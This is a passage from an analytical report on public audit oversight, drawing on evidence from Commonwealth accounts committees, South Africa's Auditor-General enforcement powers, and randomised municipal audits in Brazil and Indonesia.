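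Mills and de Lay found virtually no evidence on whether legislative oversight improves public services. They also found no experiments, which did not surprise them, because researchers cannot assign different committees to national parliaments. Following individual recommendations, as Elston and Zhang did in Britain, would be more feasible, but it requires governments to publish what they did about each one. The countries with the weakest committees are probably the least likely to do that.

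### How committees rate themselves

Since 2018 the UK branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA UK) has asked committees to rate themselves against benchmarks. These include independence from government, an adequate budget, skilled and non-partisan staff, access to records, and firm arrangements for following up recommendations. Under the follow-up benchmark, a committee should summon senior officials to explain themselves if they are slow to act.

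Hamilton's *Self-reflections and Measuring Effectiveness of Public Accounts Committees from across the Commonwealth* reports self-assessments from the first 39 committees. They considered themselves mostly compliant, rating their power to summon people and papers highest and their budget, staff and follow-up lowest. The typical committee in this group can therefore call an official to a hearing, but has trouble finding out afterwards whether the official did what the committee asked.

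Committees were also much more satisfied with their relationship with the audit office than with their government's responses. Of 38 that answered on both, only one was more satisfied with the government's responses. Members complained that governments replied slowly, sometimes did not reply at all, and accepted recommendations but did not carry them out. They also said that most of them were not auditors and lacked the skills to ask technical questions. In some small jurisdictions the auditor general is also the committee's clerk, and so has to support the committee as well as supply its evidence.

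Funding is a particular difficulty because many parliaments depend on the government for it. This gives the government a say in how many people a committee can hire to examine government spending. Hamilton writes that small budgets lead to too few inquiries, staff, training courses and field visits.

Fifty-two committees had completed the exercise by early 2020. CPA UK's *Self-reflections from Public Accounts Committees, Two Years On* (2021) gives results from 19 committees, mainly in Africa and the Pacific, that had answered an updated questionnaire since December 2020. Ratings rose on most benchmarks. Follow-up was one of the two that improved most, but it still had the second-lowest rating, above budgets, which did not change overall.

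If the improvement is real, committees found ways to follow up more without more money. But CPA UK trains the committees that fill in its questionnaire, and members who have just attended a workshop on good practice may feel obliged to report progress. The ratings are more convincing as evidence of the problems committees face than as measures of their performance. A committee has little to gain from falsely claiming that its government ignores it, except perhaps a larger budget, and committees in very different countries describe the same problems.

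### Backlogs in India and Pakistan

A committee that meets part-time can question officials about only a fraction of what its auditors publish. India deals with this by requiring written answers. Each audit paragraph in the Comptroller and Auditor General's reports sets out a finding, and the public accounts committee selects some for detailed examination. Ministries answer the others in action taken notes, which state what they have done to correct the problem. The auditors vet each note before it becomes final.

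An action taken note is therefore a stronger document than a British department's entry in a progress report, because auditors outside the ministry have vetted it. It also gives the ministry something to answer even when there is no hearing. However, vetting can cause delay, because a note can go back and forth between the ministry and the auditors.

This system can produce one backlog of paragraphs on which a ministry has not supplied an acceptable note, and another of paragraphs the committee has selected but not yet discussed. Suppose the auditors publish 300 paragraphs in a year, and the committee selects 30 but has time to discuss only 20. If ministries supply acceptable notes on 200 of the other 270, the year ends with 80 paragraphs outstanding, 70 because of the ministries and 10 because of the committee. Extra hearings would clear the 10 but do little about the 70, unless the committee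 used them to question ministries about the missing notes. If only the total is reported, a government could blame the committee for delays that its ministries mostly caused.

Delay also weakens hearings. By the time a committee reaches an old audit paragraph, the officials who made the decision may have moved to other posts, as often happens in Britain, and the programme may have ended. The committee can then at best make the easily accepted recommendation that the mistake not be repeated.

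Pakistan's committee has reduced its backlog of audit reports and adopted a digital system for recording and tracking its work. It can also direct departments to recover money, but it passes these cases to the department concerned or to an investigating body, such as the Federal Investigation Agency, where many remain pending. Clearing the committee's backlog can therefore create another one elsewhere, which the committee's figures may not include.

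### Reopening old recommendations in the Cayman Islands

A committee can also return to recommendations that others have stopped discussing. In April 2026 the auditor general of the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, published a summary of outstanding recommendations from both the audit office and the public accounts committee, and the committee then held public hearings on it. Radio Cayman's *Summary of Public Accounts Committee Meeting* (2026) records the status that three bodies reported on 9 September.

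| Body | Recommendations | Reported complete | In progress | Not accepted or reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Services Authority | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Ministry of Health | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ministry of Finance | 57 | 32 | 19 | 6 |

Together the bodies reported completing 56 of 90 recommendations, or 62%. All of these figures are the bodies' own claims. The Health Services Authority had 17 recommendations on a list of outstanding ones in April and reported 14 of them complete in September. The authority may have worked quickly once it knew a hearing was coming, the list may have been out of date, or the authority may have overstated its progress. The committee would need the auditors to check a sample to tell which.

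Twelve of the 16 recommendations to the health ministry were more than five years old. GAO would have stopped counting them toward its implementation rate by then, and a ministry might reasonably have expected never to hear about them again. The ministry rejected one recommendation, to extend a health programme to more of the population, because of the cost. It said it was exploring a cheaper way to reduce the price of medicines. That is a better answer than leaving the recommendation open indefinitely.

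Michael Nixon, the finance ministry's acting head, began the hearing with a list that marked some recommendations as rejected. During the hearing he moved several of them to "in progress" and promised to review them again. The committee could not compel him to do this, so its questioning probably changed his answer. However, a recommendation under review is not much closer to implementation than a rejected one, and this change would raise the acceptance rate without altering anything in the ministry. Nixon also said he could not give precise completion dates for some of the remaining work because it depended on changes across the public service.

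One of the recommendations concerned concessions, which the government approves case by case with no formal policy. Responsibility for the recommendation had passed to another ministry, but the finance ministry was drafting the policy and expected to put it to the Cabinet before the end of 2026, a date the committee can check.

### Too little capacity or too little will

Committee members mostly blame their difficulties on a lack of staff, time and powers. In 2013, Lesotho's committee had 25 members and no staff, yet reported meeting on at least 100 days a year. Mills and de Lay found that several studies identify having no power to demand a response as a barrier. Pelizzo and Kinyondo list six African governments whose departments had declined to give their committees complete financial information. If these are the main problems, the remedies are fairly cheap. Parliaments could hire a few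 researchers and oblige governments to reply by a fixed date.

Extra staff do not seem to be enough, however. The seven Asian committees that answered the 2009 survey had 5.6 staff on average, against 3.3 worldwide. They held more meetings and hearings than committees elsewhere but completed fewer inquiries and produced fewer reports. Headcount may also be misleading. Pelizzo and Kinyondo point out that a parliament can create jobs to reward political supporters, and that a few trained researchers are more useful than many unskilled ones. Requiring governments to reply has limits too, since Australian governments have missed most of the deadlines their parliament set.

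The rival explanation is that governing parties do not want these committees to succeed, and usually have the votes to prevent it. Botswana's ruling party disciplined members to make them follow the party line on scandals involving the government. Namibia's committee did not press hard when tax revenue paid for a ruling-party congress. In Uganda, the prime minister refused to appear after the committee found serious financial irregularities in his office. When Samoa's committee answered the 2009 survey, its chair was an associate minister from the prime minister's ministry, so more research support would not have made it independent.

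Pelizzo and Kinyondo's data do not support their claim that party control of appointments in particular makes committees ineffective. Parties choose the members of four of the eight committees described as ineffective and two of the other three. One of the eight is in Swaziland, now Eswatini, which has no parties in its parliament. The sample is tiny, and the judgments of effectiveness come from press reports and other analysts, so the data do not rule out an effect of party control either.

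A governing-party majority also cannot by itself make a committee ineffective. The British committee normally has one when the government has a majority in the Commons. Australia's federal committee has had both a governing-party majority and a governing-party chair, yet it helped to change the procurement rules. Whether members are punished for embarrassing their own party probably matters more. Where a party can end a member's career for asking an awkward question, an opposition chair will have trouble getting a critical report through the committee.

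The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the government often controls the committee's budget. A committee may have no researchers because the country is poor or because ministers prefer it that way. A questionnaire that only counts staff cannot distinguish between these reasons. Hedger and Blick suggested that even a fully functional committee could achieve little in a hostile political environment, but they presented this as a proposition for researchers to test.

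Opening hearings to the public has the best evidence of any remedy in this literature, and it affects members' motives as much as their capacity. Mills and de Lay report three studies that found benefits, in Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania. In Ghana, televised hearings put pressure on the committee to become more competent and to examine audit reports sooner. Members have more to lose by neglecting a televised hearing than a private one. These are case studies, though, and governments that allow cameras may already be more tolerant of criticism than those that refuse.

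Mills and de Lay suggest experiments in local government, which has many similar councils to compare. A researcher could give trained staff to the audit committees of some randomly chosen councils and require written replies from the executives of others. If capacity is the main obstacle, both groups should implement more recommendations than councils left unchanged. If the majority party is the obstacle, the extra staff would produce better reports, and the executives would reply on time but commit to very little.

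## South Africa: an audit office given power to enforce its findings

South Africa's audit office has powers that most audit offices and public accounts committees lack. Since April 2019 its head, the Auditor-General, has been able to give officials binding instructions about serious irregularities. If officials ignore an instruction to recover lost money, the Auditor-General can make them repay it themselves.

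Before it gained enforcement powers, South Africa's audit office could only report problems and recommend improvements, according to *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action*, a university legal commentary from the Dullah Omar Institute. Some bodies left the same problems uncorrected for years. Ditsobotla, a municipality in North West province, has received a disclaimer, the worst audit result, nine years running, according to the Auditor-General's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes* for 2024–25. A disclaimer means the auditors could not find adequate evidence for most of the accounts.

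President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Public Audit Amendment Act in November 2018, while irregular and wasteful spending was still rising. Kimi Makwetu, then Auditor-General, said the law would give his office the power to act against the officials responsible, according to SAnews' *New audit law to hold accounting officers liable* (2018).

### From notice to certificate of debt

The Act applies to a "material irregularity", which acts.co.za's *material irregularity* defines as a breach of legislation, fraud, theft or a breach of fiduciary duty that an audit identifies. It must also have caused, or be likely to cause, a significant loss of money, the misuse or loss of an important public resource, or serious harm to a public body or the general public. The irregularity need not involve dishonesty. The office has used the power against municipalities that overpaid consultants and others whose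 sewage works polluted rivers.

The office first notifies the accounting officer, who in a municipality is the municipal manager. If the officer does not deal with the problem, the Auditor-General can put specific recommendations, with a deadline, in the audit report on that body. These normally call for recovering the loss, preventing a repeat and disciplining those responsible. She can also refer the case to a body that can investigate it, such as the police, an environmental regulator or the Special Investigating Unit, which investigates corruption and sues to recover public money.

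If the manager does not implement the recommendations, the Auditor-General takes remedial action, which is a binding instruction on the same matters. If the state has lost money, the instruction must direct the manager to work out the loss and recover it. If the manager fails to do so, section 5B of the *Public Audit Act, 2004 (Act No. 25 of 2004)* (acts.co.za, 2004) provides that the Auditor-General "must", subject to some exceptions, issue a certificate of debt, which requires the manager to repay the money personally. The manager can argue against the certificate in writing and may then have a hearing before an advisory committee. Collecting the debt is left to others, who in a municipality are the mayor and council.

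The steps take a long time. Emthanjeni, a small municipality in the Northern Cape, paid 2.86 million rand for financial reporting that its own staff could have done. The office notified the municipal manager in September 2023. It then set deadlines of May 2025 for its recommendations and February 2026 for its binding instruction, and concluded that the manager had missed both. In May 2026 it asked the council and the provincial government to step in, and gave the premier until November to report back.

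### Seven years of cases

The Auditor-General of South Africa had notified municipalities of 516 material irregularities by May 2026. Nobody was addressing 432 of them (84%) before the notice. Managers have since resolved 261 of the 516 (51%). Some of the unresolved ones appear in more than one row below.

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Referred to an investigating body | 81 |
| Recommendations in the audit report | 21 |
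| Binding remedial action | 15 |
| Remedial action ignored and provincial leaders asked to act | 12 |
| Certificate of debt process started | 3 |
| Certificate of debt issued | 1 |

In 305 of the 516 cases the irregularity cost money or was likely to, and the office estimates the total loss at R10.23 billion. It counts R1.69 billion (17%) of this as recovered, being recovered or prevented from being lost, but only R0.71 billion has already been recovered. The office has assessed another R4.62 billion as not recoverable. Much of the rest is still outstanding.

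The powers also cover national and provincial government. The Parliament of South Africa (2024) put the combined benefit across all levels at R3.47 billion, of which R1.55 billion had been recovered.

Referrals have led to many criminal investigations but little recovered money. Water inspectors have opened criminal investigations in 25 of the 43 municipal cases they received and sent 17 to prosecutors, and provincial inspectors have opened criminal cases over 10 of 15 landfill sites. The Special Investigating Unit had received 32 cases from all levels of government by May 2026, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2026). It had finished eight investigations and recovered just over R6.3 million. The president must authorise each of its investigations by proclamation, which can take months.

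### One certificate

The Auditor-General issued the first certificate of debt six and a half years after the power to do so took effect. *AG office reaches milestone after first certificate of debt issued* (Ndenze, 2025) reported it in November 2025. According to *AG holds municipal accounting officer personally responsible for case of financial mismanagement* (Engineering News), the certificate was for R4,616,074.66 plus interest, owed by the manager of Ngaka Modiri Molema District Municipality in North West, who had not recovered overpayments for water deliveries by tanker. The council suspended him in December and was still trying to collect the money in March 2026.

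Punishments actually imposed can therefore explain very little of what managers have done since 2019. The threat of punishment might explain more, since managers resolved 261 cases and nearly all of them knew the law allowed a certificate of debt. But nobody had to pay in the first six years, so if the threat worked, it did so even though the chance of having to pay seemed very small.

The notice may also work simply because it goes to one named official, describes one problem and requires a response. Australian auditors found that departments often had no deadlines for ordinary recommendations, so a formal notice might get results even without the threat of a certificate. To separate the two effects, South Africa would have to send some officials the notice without the threat, which it has not tried. Experiments elsewhere have varied the expected punishment.

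The threat seems weakest where audit results are worst. Ditsobotla, Sundays River Valley and Kannaland, three municipalities with repeated disclaimers, had implemented none of the previous year's ordinary audit recommendations. Nine of their 12 material irregularities had reached the stage of further action, compared with fewer than a third of cases nationally. Ditsobotla had two mayors in office in the same year, and 59% of the posts in its finance unit were vacant. A manager there may be unable to produce proper accounts even if they fear a certificate.

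The threat of a certificate has not made Mangaung, a large city in the Free State, follow all of the auditors' other advice. In November 2025 the Auditor-General told the city's manager that she intended to pursue a certificate over payments on a bus-route contract, and he appeared before the advisory committee in May 2026. Between those dates, her staff told a parliamentary committee that the city had still not fully implemented their recommendations on controlling overtime, according to TimesLIVE's *Mangaung municipal manager Sello More on brink of being issued certificate* (2026).

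### Did the power change behaviour?

The office's best evidence is the 84% of cases in which nothing was being done before it sent a notice, because action followed in many of them. Comparing the same cases before and after the notice is more informative than a plain implementation rate. But some managers may not have known about the irregularity until the auditors found it, and an ordinary audit finding might have prompted them to act too. The comparison also relies on the office's own judgment of whether a manager was acting and whether a case is resolved.

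The office takes on hard cases, but its successes are concentrated in the easier ones. It has notified municipalities of 110 irregularities that harm the public, mostly polluted water and badly run landfill sites, which are expensive to fix. Among the cases it assessed, municipalities had addressed the harm in five of the 98 that affected the public, compared with 61 of the 84 (73%) that affected public institutions. Of those 61, 39 only required municipalities to hand in overdue financial statements.

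Counting cases can also make the results look better than they are. Maluti-A-Phofung, in the Free State, has received seven notices since 2022 for failing to submit accounts, five of them in one month, each for a different year's accounts. It submitted the accounts each time, so the office records seven resolved cases. The seventh notice came because the municipality missed the deadline again in 2025.

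In a presentation, the Auditor-General of South Africa (2024) defined a case as resolved when the accounting officer has taken all possible steps, whether or not the public gets its money back. Greater Tzaneen overpaid its employees an estimated R3.2 million for unused leave because of an old fault in a computer system. The council corrected the fault, wrote off the loss and held nobody responsible, and the office counted the case as resolved. That was probably fair, but readers could easily assume that the 51% figure reflects better outcomes than this.

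In the office's defence, it does not simply take municipalities' word. Chris Hani District Municipality investigated a consultancy contract and concluded that it had lost nothing. The office, which put the loss at R68 million, doubted that the investigation was independent and referred the case to the Special Investigating Unit. The office also includes the 17 cases it has dropped when it calculates the 51%. It admits that the process is "not yet having the desired impact" in local government.

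Audit results improved most where the office used the power most directly. The number of municipalities with disclaimers fell from 35 in 2019–20 to eight in 2024–25, and the share submitting accounts on time rose from 92% to 98% in three years. The office credits both its notices and the pressure and support from national and provincial government, and nobody has separated their effects. But six municipalities got better audit results without fixing the underlying weaknesses as the office had instructed.

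Overall audit results have barely changed. Between 2020–21 and 2024–25, 72 municipalities improved, 38 got worse and 145 stayed the same. Those that got worse account for 24% of municipal spending and those that improved for 13%, so municipal money is probably no better managed overall than before. The office already had its enforcement power in 2020–21 but was still extending it, from 94 audited bodies that year to 170 the next.

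The Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *2019/20 PFMA Audit Outcomes* gives 98 clean audits in national and provincial government for 2018–19, the last year before the power took effect. A clean audit has no serious findings on the accounts, performance reporting or compliance with the law. By 2024–25 the number had risen by about half, to 151 out of 417 bodies, according to EWN's *Public sector uses unqualified audit reports to mask financial failures, notes AG* (2026). But those 151 bodies control only 12% of the budget. TimesLIVE's *Unimpressed AG warns of minimal progress in audit outcomes* (2026) reported that Tsakani Maluleke, the current Auditor-General, saw "no clear improvement" in outcomes.

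The notices therefore probably got officials to deal with many particular problems, above all missing accounts. There is little sign that officials became more careful in general, the effect expected of a strong deterrent. Internal controls had improved in half of the cases that called for it, and the office says managers often fix the control that failed without improving the rest.

### The auditor as a party

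With these powers, the same office finds the irregularity, writes the instruction, judges whether the manager obeyed it and decides whether the manager owes money. Auditees have more reason to fight a finding that could leave a manager personally in debt. In February 2026 formal disputes over audit findings were already holding up the reports on Cape Town, Johannesburg and Ekurhuleni, according to Daily Maverick's *Cape Town, Joburg and Ekurhuleni locked in dispute with AG* (2026). The office would not discuss the details, but the disputes suggest that a city might resist strongly if its manager's own money were at stake.

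In the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Material irregularities in national and provincial government* (2022), Maluleke answered that her office does not take over the duties of officials or investigators, and described its role as a "complementary mechanism". The instructions give this some support, since they mostly tell managers to find out what the state lost, recover it and discipline those responsible, which the law already required. An order to move farm inspectors would be different, because the auditors would share the blame if the new arrangement failed.

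The office also depends on politicians more than its powers suggest, because a mayor and council must collect the debt. At 40 municipalities with open cases, the office found that 12 councils and 17 municipal public accounts committees were not monitoring those cases at all.

### Failures outside an official's control

Making a manager pay would be harsh if the loss was inherited from a predecessor and the contractor who owes the money has gone out of business. The office replies that it issues a certificate only as a last resort, for failing to act on a binding instruction and not for the original loss. It has also dropped a second case at Emthanjeni, over interest on late electricity bills, because the municipality had been short of cash for years and no individual was to blame. It dropped nine cases over poor accounting records because the weaknesses would take years to fix.

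The hearings and extra chances make the power fairer but slower to use. Of the 182 unresolved cases in which managers were acting or the office had used its powers, 157 were more than a year old. If a manager leaves, the office often has to notify the successor and start again. A draft of the law published in January 2018 included former accounting officers in its definition of "accounting officer" (Government Gazette, 2018), but the definition Parliament enacted leaves them out (acts.co.za).

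In October 2024 the office notified the manager of Matjhabeng municipality, in the Free State, of an estimated loss of R104.7 million on a debt-collection contract. The manager resigned the next month. Several officials then served as acting manager, and the office reissued the notice to one of them a year later, with more time to respond. In March 2026 the municipality still had no permanent manager.

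## Randomised audits in Brazil and Indonesia, and surveys of officials in Norway and Estonia

South Africa did not choose at random which officials would face a certificate of debt, so we cannot tell how much of officials' response came from that threat. In Brazil and Indonesia, auditors visited local officials chosen at random. The audited places should otherwise resemble the unaudited ones, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the audit.

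In Brazil and Indonesia, a central agency checked how local officials had spent central government money. That relationship is more unequal than the one between a national audit office and a ministry. The researchers also measured theft and fraud more closely than bad management, the subject of most performance audits.

### Brazil's lottery

Brazil's federal government pays its municipalities to provide schools, health care and sanitation, and each elected mayor decides with a local legislature how to spend the money. Some mayors have paid firms that exist only on paper, or paid for public works that nobody finished.

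In 2003 Brazil's federal government created a comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. The CGU holds the draw in Brasília alongside the national lottery and invites journalists and political parties to watch. Only the largest cities are exempt. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's chance of being selected in a single draw averaged 1.3%, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state.

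After a draw, 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks in the municipality. They read the accounts, inspect building works and check that services exist. In Urbano Santos, in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, they visited three schools to check whether pupils were getting lunches the federal government had paid for, and found that one school had received none for a year. The CGU puts its reports online and sends them to prosecutors, the federal police, the courts and the municipal legislature.

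### What voters did with the findings

The lottery began in the first half of 2003, and municipal elections followed in October 2004. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared 373 first-term mayors, all eligible for re-election. The CGU published its audit findings on 205 of them before the vote and on 168 afterwards, so the second group shows how voters treated similar mayors without having seen a report.

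On average, publishing the reports before the vote made little difference. Voters re-elected 40% of mayors whose reports came out before the vote and 41% of those whose reports came out after it. But the effect depended on how many corrupt acts the reports listed. Among mayors whose reports came out before the vote, about 53% of those with no corrupt acts won again, compared with about 20% of those with three. Among the other mayors, the re-election rate stayed close to 40% almost regardless of what the auditors had found.

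Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt, then raised or lowered their opinion depending on what the audit found. Publishing an audit report can therefore help a mayor. Local radio strengthened both effects. In municipalities with a radio station, a clean report raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 17 percentage points, while a report of two violations lowered it by 11.

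Rival candidates also publicised audit findings. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger showed the audit report to passers-by on a large television screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the CGU.

However, the estimates are fragile. Ferraz and Finan's preferred version leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. In it, each extra violation lost a mayor seven points, a result that barely passes a lenient statistical test. Including those municipalities cuts the estimate by almost half, and chance could then easily explain it. Mayors with four or more violations also did slightly better than mayors with three. A few unusual towns may account for this, but leaving out the most corrupt mayors is awkward in a study of whether voters punish corruption.

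### Corruption after an earlier audit

Whether mayors steal less after an audit matters more than how voters react, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how much corruption a municipality has until auditors have been there. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, solved this problem by using municipalities that the lottery had drawn more than once.

In each lottery between 2006 and 2013, some of the municipalities drawn had been audited before and others had not. In the 38th lottery, for example, 22 of the 60 municipalities had already been audited. Both groups had been open to selection in the same way, and the same kind of team now inspected both, so any systematic difference between them would be an effect of the earlier audit.

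Auditors found 8% fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before. The average municipality received about 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and Avis and colleagues estimate that mayors and their associates diverted about 30% of the audited money. On those figures, an earlier audit saved about 355,000 reais a year per municipality.

The effect is real but small, since most of the corruption remained. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because the comparison municipalities had also heard about audits elsewhere. Where there was a local AM radio station, each additional neighbouring municipality audited was associated with a 7.5% fall in corruption. Avis and colleagues found no such effect where there were no local media. Mayors apparently learned about audits from the news, as their voters did.

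The fall might also mean that mayors had learned to hide their thefts. If so, they would probably have switched to a different kind of fraud or moved money into programmes that auditors had not examined. Avis and colleagues looked for both and found neither. The lottery made such shifts less likely, because mayors could not predict which programmes the auditors would choose next time. Neither the auditors nor the researchers would have detected theft that left no trace.

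### What the mayors were afraid of

Mayors had to guess their odds of being audited, because the number of lottery draws depended on the federal budget and varied from one to seven a year. If they had known the exact odds, being drawn would not have changed their estimate of the chance of another audit. Because they did not, an earlier audit in their own town or a neighbouring one may have changed their behaviour by leading them to think another was more likely.

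A past audit made a municipality about 20% more likely to experience a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of its mayor. Convicted mayors are banned from running for office for at least five years. The increase was half a percentage point a year, or about 30 extra cases on a base of 140, and came mostly in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district.

To separate the motives, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave and fitted it to the audit and election results. The separation is possible because Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms. First-term mayors have both electoral and other reasons not to steal, but second-term mayors cannot run in the next election, so if they steal less when an audit seems likely, they must be worried about something other than votes.

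| Channel | How it reduces corruption | Fall in corruption in the model | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs other than votes | Mayors fear prosecution or disgrace | 13.8% | 72% |
| Electoral discipline | First-term mayors fear losing votes | 5.3% | 28% |
| Selection | Voters replace corrupt mayors | Less than 0.1% | Less than 1% |

The 8% figure compares municipalities with and without an earlier audit, all of which were subject to the lottery. The figures in the table are not portions of that 8%, because they compare the real mayors with hypothetical mayors whose audits never led to legal action or never informed voters.

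The tiny effect of selection is consistent with what happened in the 2004 elections. Only 30% of the mayors in the sample were in their second term, and only a tenth of those had gone through an audit before their re-election, so voters in those places could have chosen sensibly without affecting the national average.

The first row, which Avis and colleagues call legal discipline, covers every deterrent apart from lost votes, including damage to a mayor's reputation. The 72% is therefore an upper limit on the share due to the courts. The courts probably account for much of it, since prosecutions rose, but a retiring mayor may also want to avoid being accused of corruption on the radio. The study does not separate legal from reputational effects, which is the distinction that matters most for a system in which auditors can embarrass officials but not prosecute them.

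The model also depends on assumptions, such as how severe a legal penalty is compared with the money a mayor can steal. Avis and colleagues also made simpler comparisons. Mayors audited for the second time in the same term had committed 12.7% fewer corrupt acts than mayors audited for the first time. No election fell between the two audits, so the drop did not depend on voters replacing anyone. First-term and second-term mayors did not differ measurably. These results are consistent with the model, but their margins of error are wide enough that elections could still play a substantial role.

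### Changing the threat

In an experiment in May 2009, the CGU told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would choose 30 of them for audit a year later, which raised their chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig, whose results Avis and colleagues summarise, found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Officials could respond to the announcement before the auditors had found anything.

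Avis and colleagues report that in Puerto Rico, where municipalities have long been routinely audited, Bobonis, Camara Fuertes and Schwabe found that releasing a report just before an election cut corruption by 67% in the short term, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds of audits. Mayors there could predict the audits, which Brazil's lottery prevents. Politicians may behave well when voters are about to read an audit report, then return to old habits after the election.

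Avis and colleagues used a model to estimate that, in Brazil, raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points, which would roughly double it, would cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. They caution that the estimate is sensitive to their assumptions about mayors' initial beliefs. In the same model, raising the legal penalty by a tenth would cut corruption by nearly 10% in both groups.

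### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a grant, typically worth about $8,800, from a national development programme. Village projects normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

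Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. After the villages had finished building, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent, and called the difference missing expenditure. Some material always blows off a truck or sinks into the ground, so he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses without theft.

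In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. Estimates of the fall range from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and the lowest could be due to chance. Olken settles on about 8 points, which means that the certainty of an audit cut theft by a little under a third.

The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had received an early visit did no better than those still waiting for one, so the prospect of an audit must have caused most of the improvement. Auditors did not check who was hired, and project officials facing an audit gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Relatives may have been more reliable workers, but this looks more like officials replacing one benefit with another.

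Indonesian prosecutors seldom took village officials to court, but the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, where officials had to answer to their neighbours. Officials caught stealing could be made to repay the money in public, and the village risked losing future grants. The Indonesian audits are therefore closer than Brazil's to a system that relies on publicity, although they did have other consequences.

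A fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, perhaps because most of the problems auditors found were procedural. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages. In half the villages officials had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, and in 38% they had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Missing paperwork may be a sign of theft but does not prove it, and officials could explain it away. The auditors' judgments were still informative, since villages they scored higher on administration tended to have less money missing.

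In Indonesia, the audits worked best where the village head had to stand for election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the spending went missing in those villages. In the model for Brazil, votes explain little more than a quarter of the audits' effect. The countries probably differ because Brazilian police and prosecutors followed up the audit reports, while Indonesian village heads had more to fear from the next election. If so, neither percentage would necessarily hold elsewhere, and an audit's effect depends on which punishment officials think they might face.

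### Inviting the villagers

Olken also tried to get residents to monitor the projects. He chose these villages in a separate random draw, so only some of them also expected an audit. Every project team had to explain its spending at public meetings before it could receive the next part of the grant, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite. In Java it is rude to attend such a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally sends the invitations.

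His staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations in each of these villages, and in about half of the villages they attached an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned hundreds of comments. But missing expenditure fell only slightly on average, by an amount that chance could explain.

The invitations reduced missing wages. A labourer who has not received his full pay has reason to complain, but nobody in particular loses when a road contains too little gravel, and materials made up about three-quarters of the spending. The comment forms helped only when schoolchildren took them home, which kept village officials from giving them to their supporters. Like the taxpayers who could not file a bid protest in the United States, most villagers had too little at stake to pursue missing materials.

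A later reanalysis complicates this conclusion. Olken encouraged participation in 401 villages, 190 of which also expected an audit, and his main results average over villages that did and did not expect one. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, separated the two groups and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending where villages expected no audit, but had no effect where they expected one. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors once they knew an audit was coming.

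If that is right, the original experiment underestimated what ordinary residents can do, and the two kinds of monitoring are partly substitutes. But the finding comes from dividing the same villages after the results were known, so it needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it. Another possible explanation is that the audit deterred the easiest thefts and left villagers less to catch.

### Bad management in the same audits

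Most problems that national audit offices report are not theft. The Brazilian data include some evidence about ordinary incompetence, because the CGU classifies each problem it finds as either corruption or mismanagement, which includes badly completed documents and poorly stored medical supplies.

An earlier audit had no measurable effect on mismanagement. The estimate is a fall of 2.3%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%. That range includes the 8% fall found for corruption, so the data do not show that audits affected the two differently.

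If the difference is real, it has two good explanations. One is that nothing happened to mayors who managed badly. Legal action became more likely the more corruption auditors reported in a municipality, but reports of mismanagement did not make it more likely. The CGU published both kinds of finding, so for mismanagement the programme came close to testing findings without sanctions, and the findings had no visible effect.

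The other explanation is that a mayor can choose to stop stealing, but a town without trained staff will go on losing documents whatever the penalty. In South Africa, where the law did penalise mismanagement, officials handed in overdue accounts but rarely repaired sewage works. This suggests that pressure helps most where the remedy is cheap and within the official's control.

### Asking the officials

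Researchers who study performance audits have mostly lacked lotteries that decide who gets audited, and some have surveyed audited officials instead. In Norway, Kristin Reichborn-Kjennerud and Åge Johnsen surveyed civil servants who had experienced the national audit office's performance audits, and Ringa Raudla and colleagues surveyed audited officials in Estonia.

In surveys of this kind, researchers ask officials directly whether an audit was useful and whether their organisation changed anything because of it. They can then compare the answers with the officials' other responses, such as whether the audit was of good quality, whether the auditors listened to objections, and whether parliament or the media took an interest. The surveys can pick up changes that an implementation rate misses.

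But the officials are judging their own organisations, and the Australian audits found that departments often overstate their progress. Officials have less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous questionnaire than in a formal report to the auditor, but they may still overrate their own reforms without meaning to. Those who answer may also be the ones with the strongest views about the audit, for or against it.

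The factors associated with favourable answers are even harder to interpret. If officials who thought the auditors were open-minded are also more likely to report changes, the reason may be that open-minded auditors write more practical recommendations or get more cooperation. But an official who already wanted the reform would probably find the auditors reasonable and the report excellent, and would have carried out the reform anyway. An official whose department came out badly may remember the same auditors as arrogant.

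Departments that received more attention from parliament and the media might have changed more without the attention having caused it. Journalists and politicians focus on serious failures, which a ministry has reasons to correct even if nobody writes about them. Attention might equally be what makes a reluctant ministry act, as Paul argues for Congress. One survey, in which the same person reports the attention, the quality of the audit and the change, cannot distinguish these explanations.

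### Two kinds of evidence that do not add up

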